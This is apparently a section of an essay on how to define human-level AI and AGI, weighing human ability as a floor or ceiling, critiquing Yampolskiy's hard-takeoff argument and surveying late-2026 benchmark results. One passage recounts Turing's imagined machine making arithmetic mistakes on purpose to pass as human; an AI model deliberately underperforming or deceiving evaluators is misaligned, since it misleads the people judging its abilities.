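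The LessWrong *general intelligence* entry argues that people tend to underestimate how much structure tasks share. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between captaining a ship and working as a smith, not knowing that both rely on the same parts of the brain to control movement and correct errors. At one extreme, anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one; at the other, a program can play perfect tic-tac-toe and be useless at everything else. Most pairs of tasks must fall in between.

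Recent AI systems provide some evidence that a system can handle many kinds of tasks without losing much skill at each. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues judge the leading language models to have reached an expert level, which includes gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problems in several fields. This does not refute Goldfeder and colleagues, because a specialist with the same resources might do better still. To find out, researchers would have to train specialists and generalists with equal resources and compare them on many pairs of tasks, including some that look unrelated.

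## What human limits imply for human-level AI

Human-level AI is a system that matches people across the tasks people can do. Suppose a machine could learn some tasks that no person could. Whether this matters for human-level AI depends on whether human ability is a minimum the system must reach or a maximum it cannot exceed.

If human ability is the minimum for human-level AI, a machine must do at least as well as people on every task on some list. If human ability is also the ceiling, the machine cannot do better than people on those tasks, so it has to match people exactly, including their mistakes.

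The company in Yampolskiy's story treats human ability as a maximum when it excuses its machine for failing to multiply 317 by 913. But the company could fix this by adding a calculator, and the machine would still do everything else as well as people do. If human ability is only a minimum, the machine with the calculator would still be human-level AI.

Exact matching makes sense for a machine that has to pass for a person. In the 1950 paper that introduced his imitation test, Turing imagined asking a machine to add 34,957 and 70,764. It waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing thought the machine would have to make such mistakes on purpose, or its arithmetic would give it away. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls a system "strict AGI" if it behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Schneider thinks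 today's chatbots would need some of their skills "dumbed down" to qualify.

A machine might still inherit human limits from its training. A program that learned only to predict what people write would tend to reproduce their errors. But training does not have to rely on imitation. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that systems can surpass people by playing against themselves or exploring simulated worlds, and AlphaZero did so at chess through self-play.

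Human failures therefore don't limit what human-level AI could do. If anything, they make such an AI slightly easier to build, since it only has to do things that some people can do.

### Definitions that use people as the standard

Most current definitions of AGI set a minimum level of ability. A 2025 Google DeepMind statement, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

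*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this by adapting psychologists' tests of human abilities. It divides cognition into ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 points. In October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but no marks for storing new long-term memories.

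No ability can earn more than 10 points, so being far better than people at one ability does not make up for being worse at another. The scoring also ignores most human limits. For example, the working memory tests include recalling a short list of digits, and a machine that could recall a million digits would get the same marks as one that could recall only the short list.

Many people would score below 100. Henry Molaison, who could not form lasting memories of facts, would have lost most of the points for memory storage, and a blind professor would lose most of those for vision. This is not a mistake in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which describes a typical educated adult, but it means that a score below 100 doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also criticizes the definition for not specifying whether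 a machine may wait for someone to prompt it.

Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition unnecessarily narrow. Their criticism would be fair if the educated adult were a model to copy, but it is weaker when the adult is a minimum, because a machine that scored 100 could also do things that no adult can.

An earlier proposal allowed more explicitly for abilities beyond the human range. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified AI systems in 2023 by depth, or how well they do particular tasks, and breadth, or how wide a range of tasks they can do. They measured depth against skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system as well as the top 10%, a "virtuoso" system as well as the top 1%, and a "superhuman" system better than everyone. They called a system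 a superintelligence only if it was superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and suggested that it might also have skills no human has, such as communicating with animals.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could perform so well on so many tasks. But Morris and colleagues asked for a wide range of tasks, not an infinite one. A more serious difficulty is that percentiles can't measure skill at tasks every human fails, so the scale can't measure the skills that would set a superintelligence apart from people.

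Chen and colleagues, in the 2026 *Nature* article that treats humans as paradigm examples of general intelligence, start from a looser idea. They require a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and conclude that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues disagree, citing a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which a machine passes if it can go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. They think the test shows that language alone is not enough for intelligence, and that people adapt well to new surroundings. The test does measure adaptability, but it also requires a body, so someone paralysed from the neck down would fail even if they could tell a helper exactly where to look for the cups.

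The Hendrycks and Chen groups reached opposite conclusions within a few months of each other. AI models had improved in that time, but the groups' definitions also differ. Hendrycks's group requires every ability on its list, whereas Chen's requires only most of what people can do.

Anyone who defines human-level AI must also decide which humans to compare it with. Majumdar objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools. If a human-level AI must be able to do everything that at least one person can do, then no person has human-level intelligence, because nobody can match the best specialist in every field. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by explicitly excluding the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people from their definition.

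### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues compare definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it, and by which tasks count. Depending on the definition, these are all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do.

Their own proposal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, requires learning. A system must be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", presumably including the best specialists. Human ability is again a minimum, but a much higher one than Hendrycks and colleagues set. No system could meet this standard if it is taken literally, because people already do some tasks perfectly. Most adults can learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe, and no machine can play better than that. The definition needs an exception for such tasks, or has to count doing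 them faster as doing them better.

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure the speed of learning, because tests of performance would have to cover an ever-growing list of tasks. But testers can only measure this speed on particular tasks, so they would still need a list. They would also have to decide whether to measure speed in hours, examples, attempts or money, and a machine can learn faster than people by one of these measures and slower by another.

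They also reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, though they accept that human performance can be a useful reference point early on. Rejecting his view fits awkwardly with their definition, since nobody can tell whether a machine exceeds people without measuring people too.

Their preference for specialists is consistent with adaptability if one adaptable system can produce many specialists, much as medical students can become surgeons or psychiatrists. But then the goal is to build something like the student, who could still enter many specialties. That versatility is close to what Hassabis means by general intelligence.

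### From AGI to superintelligence

Yampolskiy draws a much more dramatic conclusion from human limits. His argument runs as follows:

1. An AGI can learn anything that any agent can learn, so its skills include those of every narrow AI.
2. It can therefore do anything a superintelligence can do, so AGI and superintelligence are the same.
3. Therefore no time passes between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence.

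Yampolskiy supports the second step by citing Nick Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence: one that thinks like a person but much faster, one that works like a large group of people, and one that can do things people can't. Yampolskiy says an AGI could be all three. He concludes that the debate about takeoff, the transition to superintelligence, "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", meaning a very fast transition.

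No finite machine could be an AGI by his definition, because for any such machine there is some random table that it cannot memorise. Even if one could be, the second step would not follow, because being able to learn something is different from having learned it. A machine that could learn anything but needed a thousand years to learn medicine would satisfy the first step without being a superintelligence. His restriction to what is "efficiently learnable", a term he does not define, does not rule out such a machine.

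The third step turns a choice of words into a prediction. Bostrom and others use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and Bostrom considered durations from minutes to centuries. Suppose engineers build a machine in 2030 that matches people at everything, and keep improving it until 2060, when it can learn whatever any agent can learn. Many researchers would call the 2030 machine AGI and say that the takeoff lasted 30 years. Yampolskiy would call it human-level AI and save "AGI" for the 2060 machine, so by his definition AGI and superintelligence would arrive together. Under either definition, the machines and the dates would be the same, and people would have 30 years to prepare.

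He also writes that the gap in ability between people and AGI is far greater than the gap between AGI and superintelligence. But he defines AGI and superintelligence as equal, so the second gap is zero, and we learn little from the comparison about the size of the first. If the gap between people and AGI is very large, that could even be a reason to expect that crossing it will take a long time.

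There is a better argument that the first AGI would be far ahead of people in many ways. Computers overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. A machine meets a standard like that of Hendrycks and colleagues only when its weakest ability reaches the human level, and by then its strongest abilities may have been superhuman for decades. Schneider warns that superintelligence could surprise people who don't expect it until a machine acts just like us.

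Even so, such a machine would not yet be a superintelligence, because its weakest abilities would have only just reached human level. How soon those abilities improved would depend partly on how much AI systems could contribute to AI research, which researchers have to learn by observation.

### How uneven AI abilities are in late 2026

AI systems have now done some things that no person had managed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a limit on how far the number of primes can stray from mathematicians' estimates. According to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, the Lean version of the proof has more than 17 million lines. A week after the presentation, Andrew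 Sutherland of MIT reported that several independent programs had accepted it. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, as they had failed for decades to prove VP ≠ VNP.

AI systems have also become much better at long tasks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

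Other kinds of paid work are harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 jobs that clients had given to freelancers, along with the finished work that each client accepted. El País reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 99 of the jobs (41.25%). Claude Opus 5.5 met it on 51.

AI models also seem weak at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about invention. However, Epoch AI compared the models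 with a successful human attempt rather than a typical one. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have found the method either.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzle test, is the most direct comparison between people and AI. Its 135 small computer games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. One model had a perfect score eight months later.

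The result depends heavily on how testers run the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other setup uses features from the model's developer to keep its earlier reasoning as well. The table combines standard-setup scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with the best scores listed by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

| Model | Standard setup | Best listed score |
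|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A model can also do well on one version of the test and very badly on another. ARC Prize reports that in November Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

The human score of 100% is misleading because it describes people as a group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that at least two people solved each game, and that the designers removed or revised any game that was too hard. On the 25 games with public results, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. On one game, only two of 14 people succeeded. Participants had one attempt at each game and played about nine games in 90 minutes, so many might have succeeded with more time. But a model that scores 100% has done something that probably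 none of these people could have done in the same conditions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares how efficiently people and an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, learned the games. For each level, the researchers took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With its developer's setup, the model used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

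People still cost far less than the model. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. The model's best run cost about $19,000, which would be about $140 a game even if it had covered all 135. Counting actions also leaves out what the model learned in training, so the result does not refute Chollet's claim that people are near the optimum. A test of superhuman adaptable intelligence could therefore rank either the person or the model first, depending on what it measured.

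ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match people's efficiency at learning. The foundation still does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because the games in its tests have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is much more open-ended. Faisal reports that the foundation's next test, due in early 2027, will measure the ability to create new ideas.

Most of these tests leave out tasks that only machines can do. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, people had completed the freelance jobs, and ARC Prize removed games that people could not solve. Such tests can still show whether a machine has reached the human minimum.

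### One standard for people and machines

In May 2026, the leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and their failures looked strange. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks with a paddle and ball.

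People in Chronicle's experiment did much the same as such a system when they were asked for a long route and used habits that suit short ones. Seven of the 13 people who tried the game that GPT-5.5 misunderstood also failed to finish it. If a critic concludes from the model's odd mistake that it has only habits from its training and no general intelligence, the critic should conclude the same about people from their poor routes, unless both kinds of error show only biases.

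The distinction between doing a task badly at first, being unable to learn it, and being unable to do it even with tools also applies to machines. Like Faloon's seven-digit span, the failures in May did not prove a permanent limit, since newer models had largely mastered ARC-AGI-3 within months. Scores also depend on tools and test conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the test discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. The first condition is a little like testing a person who remembers nothing between moves except what they read in their own notes.

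Chollet responded by allowing general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software designed for the test. This rule is reasonable for people too. It would let them use paper on a multiplication problem, but not a prepared answer sheet.

Practice can also produce skills that are narrower than they look. When Claude Opus 5 took the lead on ARC-AGI-3 in July with 30.2%, it improved much less on a private set of puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It did worse than an older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The puzzles' creator thought this was consistent with training on similar games, though no one could tell from the test what data Anthropic had used. Faloon's practice also produced a narrow skill, since it did not improve his memory for consonants.

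Successes, such as the IQ scores that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, need the same caution. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is not enough to show that Claude is a general intelligence, just as inventing chess is not enough to show that people are.

The same goes for comparisons with the best performer. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that Carlsen is good at chess, since computers play much better. By that reasoning, Claude Fable 5.2 is bad at freelance work, because it met the standard on only 99 of the 240 jobs that people had completed. If being worse than another agent at some tasks rules out general intelligence, then neither Carlsen nor Claude is generally intelligent.

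A fairer comparison would include tasks that only people have done, tasks that only machines have done, and tasks that neither has tried. People and machines would attempt all of them, with time to practise and the same rules about tools.
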